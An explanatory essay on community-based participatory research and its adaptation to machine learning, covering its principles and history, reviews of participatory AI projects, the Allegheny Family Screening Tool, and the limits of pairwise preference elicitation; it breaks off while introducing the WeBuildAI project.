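# Community-based participatory research as a way to build machine-learning systems with the people they affect

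## What community-based participatory research is and how it reached machine learning

Community-based participatory research (CBPR) is research in which a community and a team of researchers share decisions at every stage, from choosing the question to using the results. It took its present form in American public health in the 1990s, mostly in work with poor and minority communities, and later spread to education, social work and computing. One of the latest fields to take an interest in it is machine learning, which builds software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use such software to sort people, who seldom have a say in its design. Participatory machine learning is any practice that gives people outside the development team some part in shaping a system. CBPR is a demanding version of it because the shared decisions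 include what to build and whether to build anything.

Israel, Schulz and colleagues (1998) wrote *Review of Community-Based Research*, the account that later writers keep returning to. They drew on partnerships as different as a heart-disease programme in Baltimore, a study of stress in a Michigan car plant and a project against substance abuse with the Jicarilla Apache Tribe. They distinguish research *in* a community, where researchers treat the neighbourhood as a place to find subjects, from research *with* a community, where its members have influence over the whole study.

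CBPR is an approach to research rather than a technique, and researchers have combined it with surveys, neighbourhood mapping, epidemiology and clinical trials. According to *Community-Based Participatory Research for Health* (Wallerstein, Duran and colleagues, 2018), what matters is who holds power at each stage. A project therefore needs more than a focus group to count as CBPR. It needs a lasting structure with the authority to make decisions, such as a joint research team or a community advisory board, a standing group of community members that guides or reviews the work.

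### The principles

Israel and colleagues set out eight principles.

1. Community is a unit of identity. Its members feel connected to one another and share norms, interests or a sense of common fate. A scattered ethnic group can be a community in this sense, while a city may contain several communities or amount to none.
2. The work builds on what the community already has: people's skills, networks of trust, churches and other places where members meet.
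3. All partners share control over all phases, which means defining the problem, collecting data, interpreting the results and applying them.
4. Knowledge and action go together. A project need not include an intervention of its own, but the partners commit themselves to using the findings for change.
5. Learning runs in both directions, and the partners attend to inequality. Researchers learn how members explain their own situation; members learn how to do research. The partners share information, resources and decisions to offset the gap between them.
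6. The process is cyclical. Partners assess, act, look at what happened and go round again, and the cycle includes setting up ways to keep the work alive.
7. Health means physical, mental and social well-being, and its causes are economic and political as well as biological.
8. Findings go to everyone involved, in language they can follow. Researchers consult participants before they submit anything for publication, and credit them, sometimes as co-authors.

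Only the seventh principle is specific to health, which is partly why the list is so easy to apply in other fields. Israel and colleagues present each principle as a goal on a continuum, and in places they doubt whether sharing everything is sensible. For example, they ask whether it is better to train community members to analyse data or to spend scarce time interpreting the results together. This question is more pressing when the analysis consists of training a model.

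Later writers have amended the list. *Community-Based Participatory Research*, an article on lessons from American research centres for children's environmental health, adds a ninth principle, a long-term commitment to sustaining the work. It also advises each partnership to agree on its own principles, since no single set fits all. Wallerstein and colleagues report that Indigenous researchers have added the authority of tribal nations to control research, to have data returned to them and to approve publications.

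### Two roots, and a record of abuse

In the 1940s the German social psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term action research for a cycle in which people plan a change, carry it out and investigate the result. He wanted to close the gap between theory and practice. Wallerstein and colleagues call the line of work that followed the Northern tradition. In this tradition, practitioners join academics as equals to improve an institution. Teachers who study their own schools alongside university researchers are a typical case.

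The Southern tradition began in the early 1970s in Latin America, Asia and Africa, among adult educators, community developers and academics who had left universities to work with land movements. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator in exile, argued that poor communities should take part in research instead of serving as its objects. He held that the reality under study included how people perceive the facts of their own lives, so an outsider who ignored those perceptions would miss part of that reality. Freire and others, including the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda, also believed that people could use what they learned to change their conditions. The movement held its first international symposium in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1977. The eighth, also held there, in 1997, drew two thousand delegates from 61 countries.

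The name CBPR joins the "community-based" practice of American public health to the "participatory research" of the global South, and researchers still argue about what participation is for. A researcher in Lewin's line can justify it by its results, such as better data or a programme that people use. A follower of Freire wants power to shift, and would count a project as a failure if it improved only the data. Wallerstein and colleagues treat the emancipatory approach as the standard to aim for, and repeat the psychologist Edison Trickett's warning about researchers who take up CBPR mainly to recruit minorities into their own trials.

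Public-health researchers also had reason to change how they worked because many communities had stopped trusting them. Israel and colleagues found that lack of trust and respect was the obstacle mentioned most often in the literature, and they trace it to a long history of studies that brought communities no benefit, sometimes harmed them, and never reported back. The worst American case is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in Black men for four decades and kept withholding treatment long after penicillin was available. The study was participatory in one sense. Wallerstein and colleagues recall that its organisers enlisted Black church leaders, community elders and plantation owners to encourage men to take part. This local involvement did not protect the men, because nobody on their side could see or stop what the researchers were doing.

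In the 1980s, with the US government slow to act, people with HIV taught themselves the science of clinical trials and the rules of drug approval. They won seats at the National Institutes of Health and at drug companies, which gave them a say in how trials were designed and which drugs to pursue. Sendak, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Building models, building capacity*, credit this activism with advancing CBPR in HIV care. Meanwhile, federal agencies began to support community participation in other areas of public health. In 1986 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched research centres with participation central to their mission. In 1995 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences became the first of the National Institutes of Health to fund CBPR, supporting research on environmental justice, as Wallerstein and colleagues record.

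### Neighbouring practices

Several other practices have similar names, which writers use loosely. The most similar practice is participatory action research. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as work in which stakeholders (the people who use a system, are judged by it or bear its effects) help to write the research questions, design the study and interpret the results. Stakeholders do all of this in CBPR too. The two practices differ mostly in their origins and starting points. CBPR begins with a community of identity and usually with a concern about health, while participatory action research can begin with any group that has a problem to study.

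Participatory design aims to produce a system rather than a study. It grew out of labour organising, above all in Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions wanted workers to have a say over the computers that managers were introducing. Designers and workers meet in a space that belongs to neither group, often in workshops with role-play and rough prototypes, and the method is meant to expose differences of power between them. Participants shape the technology but do not necessarily govern the research, the data or the publications. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) add in *REConnect* that the standard methods assume an organisation whose staff a designer can identify and invite, and that they work poorly in communities where trust is low and influence is informal. Co-design keeps the creative cooperation of participatory design but usually drops the politics, and it tends to centre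 on a single product.

"Community-engaged research" is the loosest label, covering everything from outreach to shared leadership. At the outreach end, it can mean only recruiting participants. *Engaging Communities and Empowering Research* (2025), an account of a network of university engagement offices, gives the example of the University of Texas at El Paso, which recruits participants for clinical research through community health workers because people trust these workers. This may be good practice for a trial, but it doesn't give the community any decisions to make.

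*Shifting from "Community-Placed" to "Community-Based" Research to Advance Health Equity* describes a study of heat and housing in Detroit that made this change partway through. The partnership inherited data-collection tools that researchers had designed without community input. Community partners found one of them, a diary of daily activities, too complicated even after heavy revision. The team used it anyway, because the study had to run that summer with tools that three university ethics boards had approved, and some participants could not fill it in accurately. Sister teams in Atlanta and Phoenix, which did not use CBPR, had similar trouble. CBPR therefore gave the Detroit team no advantage with the diary, most likely because the partnership began after researchers had designed it.

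### Degrees of shared power

The best-known scale of participation comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, took examples from three US federal programmes (urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities) and ranked them on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are nonparticipation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people may hear, be heard and, under placation, advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are degrees of citizen power. In partnership, citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs, and under delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

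Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets officials claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. The ladder also gives a reason to examine advisory boards closely, since boards on different rungs might look alike in a grant application. Arnstein's example of manipulation is a rubber-stamp committee whose members sit there so that officials can "educate" them or engineer their support. A board that advises belongs to placation, and one that can negotiate belongs to partnership. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and saw obstacles among both the powerful and the powerless, including the difficulty poor communities have in organising a representative and accountable group.

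For artificial intelligence, Delgado and colleagues reduce the scale to four modes, according to how much stakeholders can decide about a system and the process that produces it. *Consulting* people means asking for their preferences, for instance by having them rank options. Sendak and colleagues describe focus groups in New York in which 57 men who have sex with men discussed whether software that predicts HIV risk would be acceptable. The men thought it might help others but not themselves. They gave their opinions but had no design decisions to make. *Including* people means letting them deliberate over options that someone else has drawn up. The HEROIC project in Louisiana comes close to this. Twelve members from each of two community organisations discussed an existing HIV prediction model with its developers and suggested local factors to add.

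To *collaborate* is to create the options together. *Designing a Mobile App to Enhance Parenting Skills of Latinx Parents* (2020) reports a CBPR project that shared power over design decisions and even business plans, though the project designed an app rather than a predictive model. To *own* a project is to shape its outcome and its procedures, including the research questions. Collectives of African language-technology researchers, who design and evaluate systems for their own communities' needs, are probably the clearest case of ownership in Delgado and colleagues' survey of the field. The four modes describe where a project stands, and Delgado and colleagues explicitly do not argue that every project should end in community ownership.

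### Where the decisions lie in a machine-learning project

A machine-learning project has seven stages at which someone has to make a choice, and a community could share in each choice. HEROIC, the running example here, aims to find people in Louisiana who might benefit from pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that prevents HIV infection.

The first stage is problem formulation, which means deciding what the system is for, what it predicts and what counts as success. HEROIC's developers had a model that gave each patient a risk score. Focus group members disliked the idea of condensing risk into one number and wanted a warm conversation about prevention suited to the individual. A community with a say in this stage could decide whether the project should score people at all.

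The developers then gather data on past cases for the model to learn from. Patient records leave out those who rarely see a doctor. Permission is also an issue, since the teams behind earlier HIV models worked under waivers of informed consent, as Sendak and colleagues point out. Partners could decide together whose records to use and on what terms. Somebody also has to define the labels, which are the answers attached to those cases. For example, a patient might count as a positive example only after a recorded infection, or also when a clinician judges that PrEP would have helped. Clinicians made these decisions for the earlier models.

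The objective is the quantity that training improves, usually a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. If it is averaged over all patients, a gain for a large group can cancel a loss for a small one. Partners could decide whether that is acceptable or whether errors on the small group should count more.

The next choice is the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone, and it depends on a value judgement. Let *p* be a patient's true probability of infection, *M* the harm of missing someone who needed help and *F* the harm of flagging someone who did not. Flagging does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless flag, the threshold should be 10 per cent; if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Data cannot determine this ratio, and people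 who live with the stigma around HIV know something about *F* that a developer does not.

When the model is deployed, an obvious decision to share is who delivers its results and where. The Louisiana groups wanted results to come through a "trusted voice", with the reasons for a high score explained, and they worried about patients receiving such news in an emergency department. Clinicians the team interviewed proposed that nurses and medical assistants use the tool instead of doctors, because patients trust them more. The last stage is upkeep. A model becomes outdated as treatments and populations change, so someone must have the authority to order its retraining or switch it off.

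Building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, involves more of these stages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* for involving stakeholders from data sourcing through long-term maintenance. These stakeholders include annotators who rank the model's answers, writers whose web pages went into the training data without their knowledge, and people who never use the system themselves, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to take notes.

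### From health informatics to the participatory turn

CBPR entered computing through health. Baker, Kreuter and colleagues (2002) applied its ideas to technology in *Using community-based participatory processes to bring health education technology to communities*. In a fuller assessment, *Integrating community-based participatory research and informatics approaches*, Unertl and colleagues (2016) compared five health-informatics projects that had used CBPR. They mapped each project onto an existing CBPR framework and looked for common successes and barriers. The benefits included research that was more relevant to the community, wider engagement and quicker translation into action. Some difficulties were familiar, such as building a lasting partnership and reconciling academic and community timetables.

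Other problems came with the technology. The partners had to define who owned what the project produced, and community organisations needed technical skills that a conventional health study would not have required. Partners can share a survey's findings by handing over a report, but software has to run on somebody's servers under somebody's licence, and a partner without the skills to maintain it depends on whoever has them. Unertl and colleagues wrote additional principles to address these problems. Their evidence is five cases selected for having used CBPR, with no comparison group, so it identifies the problems but cannot establish how common they are or whether CBPR produced the benefits. Damian and colleagues observe that CBPR offers guidance on how to work with a community, but not on how to turn what the community wants into requirements that a programmer can build and test.

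Machine-learning researchers in health did not at first adopt participatory research. Between 2018 and 2022, several teams in the United States and one in Denmark built models to predict HIV infection. Expert clinicians helped choose the input variables, define the outcome and check the results, but Sendak and colleagues found minimal engagement of patients or communities in the published studies, even though HIV patients had earlier pushed successfully for a role in designing drug trials. HEROIC was an exception, partly because its funding came through a federal HIV initiative that requires community engagement. In 2025 its team was still developing the model, and benefits to patients were some years away.

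From about 2020, interest in participation spread beyond health to content moderation, education, public services and hiring. Delgado and colleagues called this shift the "participatory turn". Its advocates borrowed from participatory design, theories of voting and deliberation, and participatory action research, and some proposed adapting CBPR itself to machine learning. People came to use the label "participatory AI" for anything from a two-hour workshop to a partnership of several years. Most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues surveyed only consulted participants.

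## What participatory machine learning has let stakeholders decide

Consulting people about a system can improve it, but critics of participatory machine learning object that the people consulted can rarely change a project's direction. Researchers choose the purpose, usually before they contact anyone outside the team, and they also pick the participants and set the agenda. They then consult the participants only once, so participants have no chance to correct the team's misunderstandings after seeing a prototype.

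Suppose a city wants software that ranks applicants for public housing, and invites twenty tenants to a workshop on how to display the rankings. The tenants may well design a clearer screen. But even if everyone involved acts in good faith, the agenda has no place for a tenant to say that the city should not rank families by computer at all, and if she says it anyway, the facilitator cannot use her objection.

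The critique depends on factual claims about how projects run, which can be checked by reading enough published projects. Those projects can also be judged against a goal set by people in the field. In 2020 the organisers of *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, hoped to involve "affected populations in shaping the goals of the overall system".

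### Eighty projects

Delgado and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Their first search paired "participatory design" and "co-design" with terms for AI, and a second added broader words such as "participation" and "deliberation". They kept papers that described the design of an AI system and reported using participatory techniques, and dropped those that only called for participation or criticised it. This left 80 papers, on subjects from education to content moderation.

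For each paper, the researchers asked why the team wanted participation, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. Two of them coded the papers and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had written papers in the set.

| What the project teams did | Projects |
|---|---|
| Aimed to improve the user experience | 80 of 80 |
| Aimed to fit the system to stakeholders' preferences and values | 52 of 80 |
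| Involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Took input on the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Took input on the model (its type, features, objective or thresholds) | 8 of 80 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI | 0 of 80 |
| Had project leads choose the participants | 74 of 80 |
| Found participants through relationships with community groups | 6 of 80 |
| Involved community stakeholders throughout | 3 of 80 |
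| Elicited preferences or values | 68 of 80 |
| Elicited preferences or values, and engaged stakeholders only once | 57 of those 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 of 80 |
| Had stakeholders deliberate early on about how they would participate | 0 of 80 |

Every team took input from stakeholders on the interface, for example on how to explain the system's output to a user. Far fewer let them influence the earlier choices about what to predict, which errors to penalise and where to put the threshold. Eight teams aimed to involve stakeholders in decisions about scope and purpose, but stakeholders may have actually changed the purpose in fewer projects.

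In 47 projects, the leads chose participants by their presumed background and recruited whoever was within reach or volunteered. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". *RelAItionship Building*, by Kim, Balloli and colleagues, still treats finding and engaging all the relevant groups as a practical challenge for projects that aim to be participatory.

Repeat contact was much more common among the few teams that did something other than ask for preferences. Of the 68 teams that elicited preferences, 57 met people only once, so at most 11 went back to the same participants. Since 18 teams in the whole set went back, at least seven of the other 12 must have done so.

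Delgado and colleagues found that some teams consulted stand-ins instead of the stakeholders themselves. Policymakers spoke for the users of a service, educators played children, and trained actors played patients for a health-counselling chatbot. Other teams put user-experience specialists between the participants and the engineers. One researcher on such a project recalled that these colleagues had talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". A few teams trained models on people's choices in a ranking exercise and let the models vote for them, so anything the exercise failed to capture was also missing from the votes.

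Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people whose job is to run stakeholder participation and turn the results into a form machine-learning teams can use. These intermediaries had trouble fitting messy, contextual accounts into the structured formats that engineers needed. A tenant's explanation of why she distrusts the housing office, for example, is hard to turn into a column of numbers. Some input may therefore be lost even when everyone wants to keep it.

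The count of zero for ruling out AI is weaker evidence than it appears, because Delgado and colleagues selected papers about designing AI systems. A team whose participants had talked it out of using AI would probably have written a different paper or none. The sample also omits much of the work published in policy reports and in journals outside computing, where some CBPR projects in health would appear. The counts date from 2023, so they cannot show what has changed since, though writers in 2026 still cite them as a description of the field.

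### Work, consultation and justice

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, their response to the call for that 2020 workshop, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned that people were using "participation" for several very different relationships. They sorted these into participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work is the labour that people put into machine-learning systems, often without knowing it. ImageNet, the collection on which researchers built much of modern image recognition, contains pictures taken by hundreds of thousands of people and labelled by online pieceworkers. Drivers who use Google Maps produce the data behind its traffic predictions. In a sense, all these people participate in every product that uses their data, but they decide nothing about those products, and many never gave consent or received pay.

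In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views in short episodes, such as a workshop, a hackathon or an online call for ideas. Architects and city planners have long worked this way, and Sloane and colleagues draw their main warning from that experience. When a city requires workshops before approving a project, developers may hold them and ignore what residents say.

Participation as justice means a long partnership that builds trust through frequent contact and benefits to both sides. Sloane and colleagues put participatory action research in this category, where CBPR would also belong. They also include resistance by people whom a technology could harm, such as the activism of the tenants' association at Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn. They doubt that a company can do this work honestly while it makes its money by extracting data.

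They accuse the field of participation-washing, which means presenting a project as participatory when those who took part could change little. They compare it with international development, where powerful agencies have manufactured the consent of the communities they claimed to involve. A workshop run this way is itself harmful, because its organisers can cite it as approval.

Part of their explanation is economic. A technology company wants to expand its product to new places without its costs rising in proportion, but a partnership needs new people, time and money in each place. The company may therefore pay for participation early on and then sell the product in towns where it has consulted nobody, which would reduce the value of even a good consultation.

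Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, offering ways to opt out and paying those whose labour improves a system. They also recommend consultation suited to its setting, long and genuine partnerships, and a searchable database of failed participation. Payment would correct one injustice, but a paid labeller would still have no say over what the labels are for. They argue from examples, many from outside machine learning, and do not estimate how common participation-washing is. The 2023 counts support the claim that participants usually had little power, but do not establish participation-washing, which also depends on what a team told the public about its project.

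### Risks that remain when people do take part

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the same worry to the 1920s, when British colonial officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs and could claim that local people had a part in government. One of their present-day cases is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting the datasets from which models learn. Participants have defined roles and clear tasks, and their work can make a dataset easier to understand and check. However, the format gives them little or no room to negotiate the data's uses. A developer could still use a carefully documented dataset to build a system that targets refugees.

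Masakhane, a network of African language researchers and speakers, is a contrasting case. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online, moved between roles as they liked and voted on meeting agendas. They gathered and evaluated the data for benchmarks of translation from English into 39 African languages. These participants set the direction of their project, but that does not automatically give them control over what others do with its results. Birhane and colleagues point out that a company could use the shared data and tools to build a profitable product and return little to the speakers, a risk they call cooptation.

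Birhane and colleagues name several other risks, including that a company's workshop could become a substitute for democratic politics. Citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account, but a private organiser chooses whom to invite to a workshop and what to do with their answers. They consider this risk most serious when a system helps to enforce the law, because coercion needs more legitimacy than a workshop can give it.

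Another risk is confusing inclusion with participation, since a person can belong to a group and never speak or vote in it. Invitations also tend to miss the worst-off, who may lack free time, literacy or the right contacts. Those who come must learn enough about the technology to judge it, and this burden affects who is willing to take part and why. Some benefits of participation, such as new skills or a sense of power, come slowly and are hard to attribute to it, so an organisation that relies on a cost-benefit analysis may conclude that the effort was wasted.

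Calling a project "participatory" is not very informative, since it can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) tried to make such judgements more exact. They examined the move from structured preference elicitation, in which researchers quantify people's values by having them choose, rank or rate options, to participatory design. From a literature review and a comparison of several existing methods, they derived ten axes for evaluating participation by people without technical training. An evaluator can assess a project on each axis separately instead of assigning it a single rung on the ladder of participation. Feffer (2026) argued in an April talk, *AI Alignment through Participation and Evaluation*, that AI researchers and practitioners understand participation poorly, and that existing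 ways of organising it cannot guarantee that a system will reflect stakeholders' values.

### Projects that aim at justice

Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, reviewed participatory AI research that makes justice an explicit aim, where one might expect to find more shared power. The research came from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and design computer systems. They searched for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that contained the phrase "participatory AI" and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract. They found 202 articles and kept 26 after screening. They then read each one with questions based on the Design Justice Principles, which ask designers, among other things, to centre the people a design affects and to act as facilitators.

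Twelve of the articles aimed to challenge inequality and existing power structures. Nine aimed at responsible AI, meaning systems that are fairer or easier to explain and hold to account, and four aimed directly at empowering a community. The timing was better than in the older set, as 18 of the 26 articles concentrated on defining the problem, the stage where a community has the most room to change a project's direction.

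This isn't evidence that the field has improved since 2023. Lupetti and colleagues selected papers for their interest in justice, and they included the kind of theoretical papers that Delgado and colleagues had excluded. Ten of the 26 papers mainly offer theory or methods, including the essay by Sloane and colleagues. Recommending in an essay that communities define the problem is easier than letting them do it. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participation is still more an ambition than a practical reality.

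Most articles did not explicitly describe how people had participated, so the reviewers had to infer it from the methods. In the largest group, ten articles, participation consisted of exchanging information about the design of AI systems. The reviewers found only four articles in which the partnership was so equal that the line between researchers and participants blurred. Eight articles included a positionality statement, in which the researchers explain how their own background and interests bear on the work.

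A project on San Diego's "smart" streetlights is one exception. One of the researchers sat on the steering committee of a local coalition, and community members contributed directly to the research. Together they held what they called a slightly dystopian hackathon, where they mocked up possible uses of the streetlights' data. The coalition used the mock-ups to show residents what was wrong with the city's use of public data, and had little interest in them as product ideas. Unlike the tenants in a one-off workshop, these participants had their own agenda and organisation.

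The review's search of academic papers probably missed many of the projects that communities run for themselves. Lupetti and colleagues acknowledge that community organisations and activists often do not publish in academic venues.

### What Allegheny County counted as engagement

Public agencies keep records of their consultations, so outsiders can check what they counted as participation. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about public-sector technology in three American places. Eight concern the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline to report possible maltreatment, the tool gives the family a risk score. The county commissioned an ethical review and several evaluations, and described its process as a model of responsible governance.

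Pandey and Saxena examined whose voices appear in the documents, what the writers call public input, how they justify decisions, where the community comes up and what is missing. In a 2019 FAQ, the county called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. It held three of them early on to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". According to the county's process evaluation, these stakeholders were staff and managers of the child-welfare department, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In the documents, "the community" means professionals who work with families, and the families whom the tool would score never appear as participants.

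In separate research published in 2019, Brown and colleagues recorded a fundamental objection from some families, who challenged the way the system treats poverty as a sign that something is wrong with a family. In the official documents, technical questions replace this political objection. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and the presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned. The ethical reviewers asked about accuracy and wrote that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. In 2024 the department evaluated the tool by its accuracy and by racial differences in which calls staff took forward.

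These are reasonable questions, and some of the answers matter a great deal. Cheng and colleagues, whom Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of calls taken forward, and that workers using their own judgement reduced it to 9 per cent. But such findings don't address the families' objection. Signs of poverty may be statistically valid predictors of the outcome the tool is meant to predict, and a parent could accept this and still hold that the county has no business counting poverty against her. Once the question of whether poverty should count as risk has been replaced by the question of whether the data predict risk, the evaluation has no place for her objection, and no official has to reject it.

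Pandey and Saxena describe a general pattern they call the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for its records before the meeting starts. Those categories cover attendance figures and comments on data security, but not a demand that the system not be used. On this account, better facilitation would not get such a demand recorded.

The Allegheny evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that. All eight documents came from the county or from people working for it, whereas the analysis includes a community-written document for each of the other two places. Families may have attended a meeting without anyone recording that they were there. The objection also eventually reached the tool's developers, since Vaithianathan, who is named first on the county's development report, was one of Brown's co-authors. The documents do show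 that the county could present its engagement as a success without reporting that any affected family had taken part.

The other two cases, Detroit and Oakland, suggest that consultation would have to be a legal condition of the decision. In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition told the city council at public hearings that the city should not use it, but in September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. Oakland's council may not approve new surveillance technology until it has considered the recommendation of a citizens' privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Even so, the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Three cases chosen for their differences cannot prove a general rule, but Oakland's residents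 had a power that the Allegheny meetings did not give anyone.

### The case for limited participation

Many practitioners know they are offering little participation but think it is still worthwhile. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", one industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues, and argued that this was "better than nothing". Others said they did what they could within limits on time and money that they had not set. They also considered that participants have jobs and families, and that few would want to sit in on every decision about a piece of software.

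This last point is sound, and Israel and colleagues made a similar one about health research when they questioned whether community members should spend scarce time learning to analyse data. But it doesn't justify leaving people out of the large decisions. The same industry researcher described full participation as having participants come to the office and make every decision, a description Delgado and colleagues call a straw man. A community could decide what a system is for in a few meetings and leave most of the rest to the engineers.

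Delgado and colleagues also dispute that some participation is always better than none. It can be worse if people give their labour and get nothing back, if it strengthens those who already dominate a community, or if it displaces a fuller process. Whether a two-hour workshop with the tenants is better than nothing therefore depends on how the city uses it. The tenants probably gain a little if the city was going to build the ranking software anyway and uses the workshop to test the screen, but they lose if it cites the workshop as proof that they approved and cancels a public hearing. The counts can't be used to tell which outcome is more common, because they cover how teams ran their projects, not what happened to the people involved.

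Since there is "not one right solution" for all projects, Delgado and colleagues ask each team to specify how much authority stakeholders will have, and over which decisions, given the time and money available. A team that only needs advice on how to word an explanation can ask for just that, but it should tell participants beforehand that the system's purpose is not up for discussion, so that they can decide whether taking part is worth their time.

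## What preference elicitation can and cannot express

In most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, researchers elicited people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, then analysed the answers. Structured preference elicitation builds the answers into the system. A program turns people's choices between options into numbers, which can affect which applicant or charity the system ranks first, not only how the screen looks. The method draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

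### From answers to a decision

Suppose a charity wants software to choose which food pantry should get each donation. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Researchers define the decision and the options. Here each option is a pantry. Participants seldom have any control over this.
2. Researchers choose the features, which are the measurable facts that describe an option, such as its distance from the donor. Participants may suggest some, but researchers decide which to keep.
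3. Participants compare pairs of options and say which they prefer. They control their answers, though they usually can't reject both options.
4. A program fits a model of each participant's preferences. The answers determine the weight on each feature, but researchers choose the type of model.
5. A rule combines the individual models into one ranking. Researchers usually choose the rule.
6. The organisation applies the ranking to new cases and decides whether to follow it.

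For the fourth step, write the features of option A as a list of numbers *x_A*, and a participant's weights as a list *w*. The option's score is *w*·*x_A*, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The standard model, known as Bradley–Terry, then gives the chance that this participant prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*w*·(*x_A* − *x_B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

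If the two scores are equal, the chance that the participant chooses A is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. The model therefore allows for people who answer close questions inconsistently. The program looks for the weights that make the participant's actual answers most probable. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that the score need not rise or fall steadily with the raw facts. The model can represent a preference for medium-sized pantries if researchers add a feature for being medium-sized.

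A common rule for the fifth step is the Borda count. With three options, each voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none, and the option with the most points wins.

In an example with invented numbers, Ana, a driver, gives nearness a weight of 4 and local poverty a weight of 1. Ben, who runs a shelter, gives nearness 1 and local poverty 4, and Chloe gives both 2. The features range from 0 to 1.

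| Pantry | Nearness | Poverty | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chloe's score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Midtown | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Southgate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ana's score for Northside is 0.8 higher than her score for Midtown, so the model predicts that she would choose Northside about 69 per cent of the time. Each pantry is one person's favourite, so a count of first choices would end in a tie. Midtown wins the Borda count and is the only pantry that nobody ranks last.

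Suppose that all three care most about evening opening, because many people who need food work during the day. Midtown closes at three o'clock. A fourth pantry, Eastfield, has the same values for nearness and poverty as Midtown but stays open until nine. Since *x_A* − *x_B* is zero for these two, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, whatever the weights. Adding a thousand participants with the same concern would make no difference, because the model has no weight for opening hours.

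If participants know the real pantries and use that knowledge when they answer, their concern about evening hours may be recorded as a preference about another feature. For example, if most pantries that open in the evening are in poor areas, the program will raise the weight on poverty, and the software will then favour pantries in poor areas, even those that close at three.

Researchers can fix this problem by asking participants for features and letting them add more later. It is harder to fix when people care about the whole pattern of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a system not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Her answer to one question should depend on what the system does in all the other cases, which the question doesn't mention. The paper proves that researchers cannot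 detect the strongest priorities of this kind from the comparisons, even if they suspect them. A well-chosen feature sometimes helps. For instance, including the number of donations a pantry has recently received turns a concern about the overall distribution into a fact about one pantry.

Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. A person asked to choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving her mother may have no settled answer, and if she picks arbitrarily, the program treats her pick as a preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. They also propose asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret the comparisons. Both changes look worthwhile, and neither requires anyone to give up power.

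### WeBuildAI

The strongest case for the method comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The staff wanted to spread the food more evenly but were unsure how to weigh this against driving time. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with the staff and others involved in the service (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

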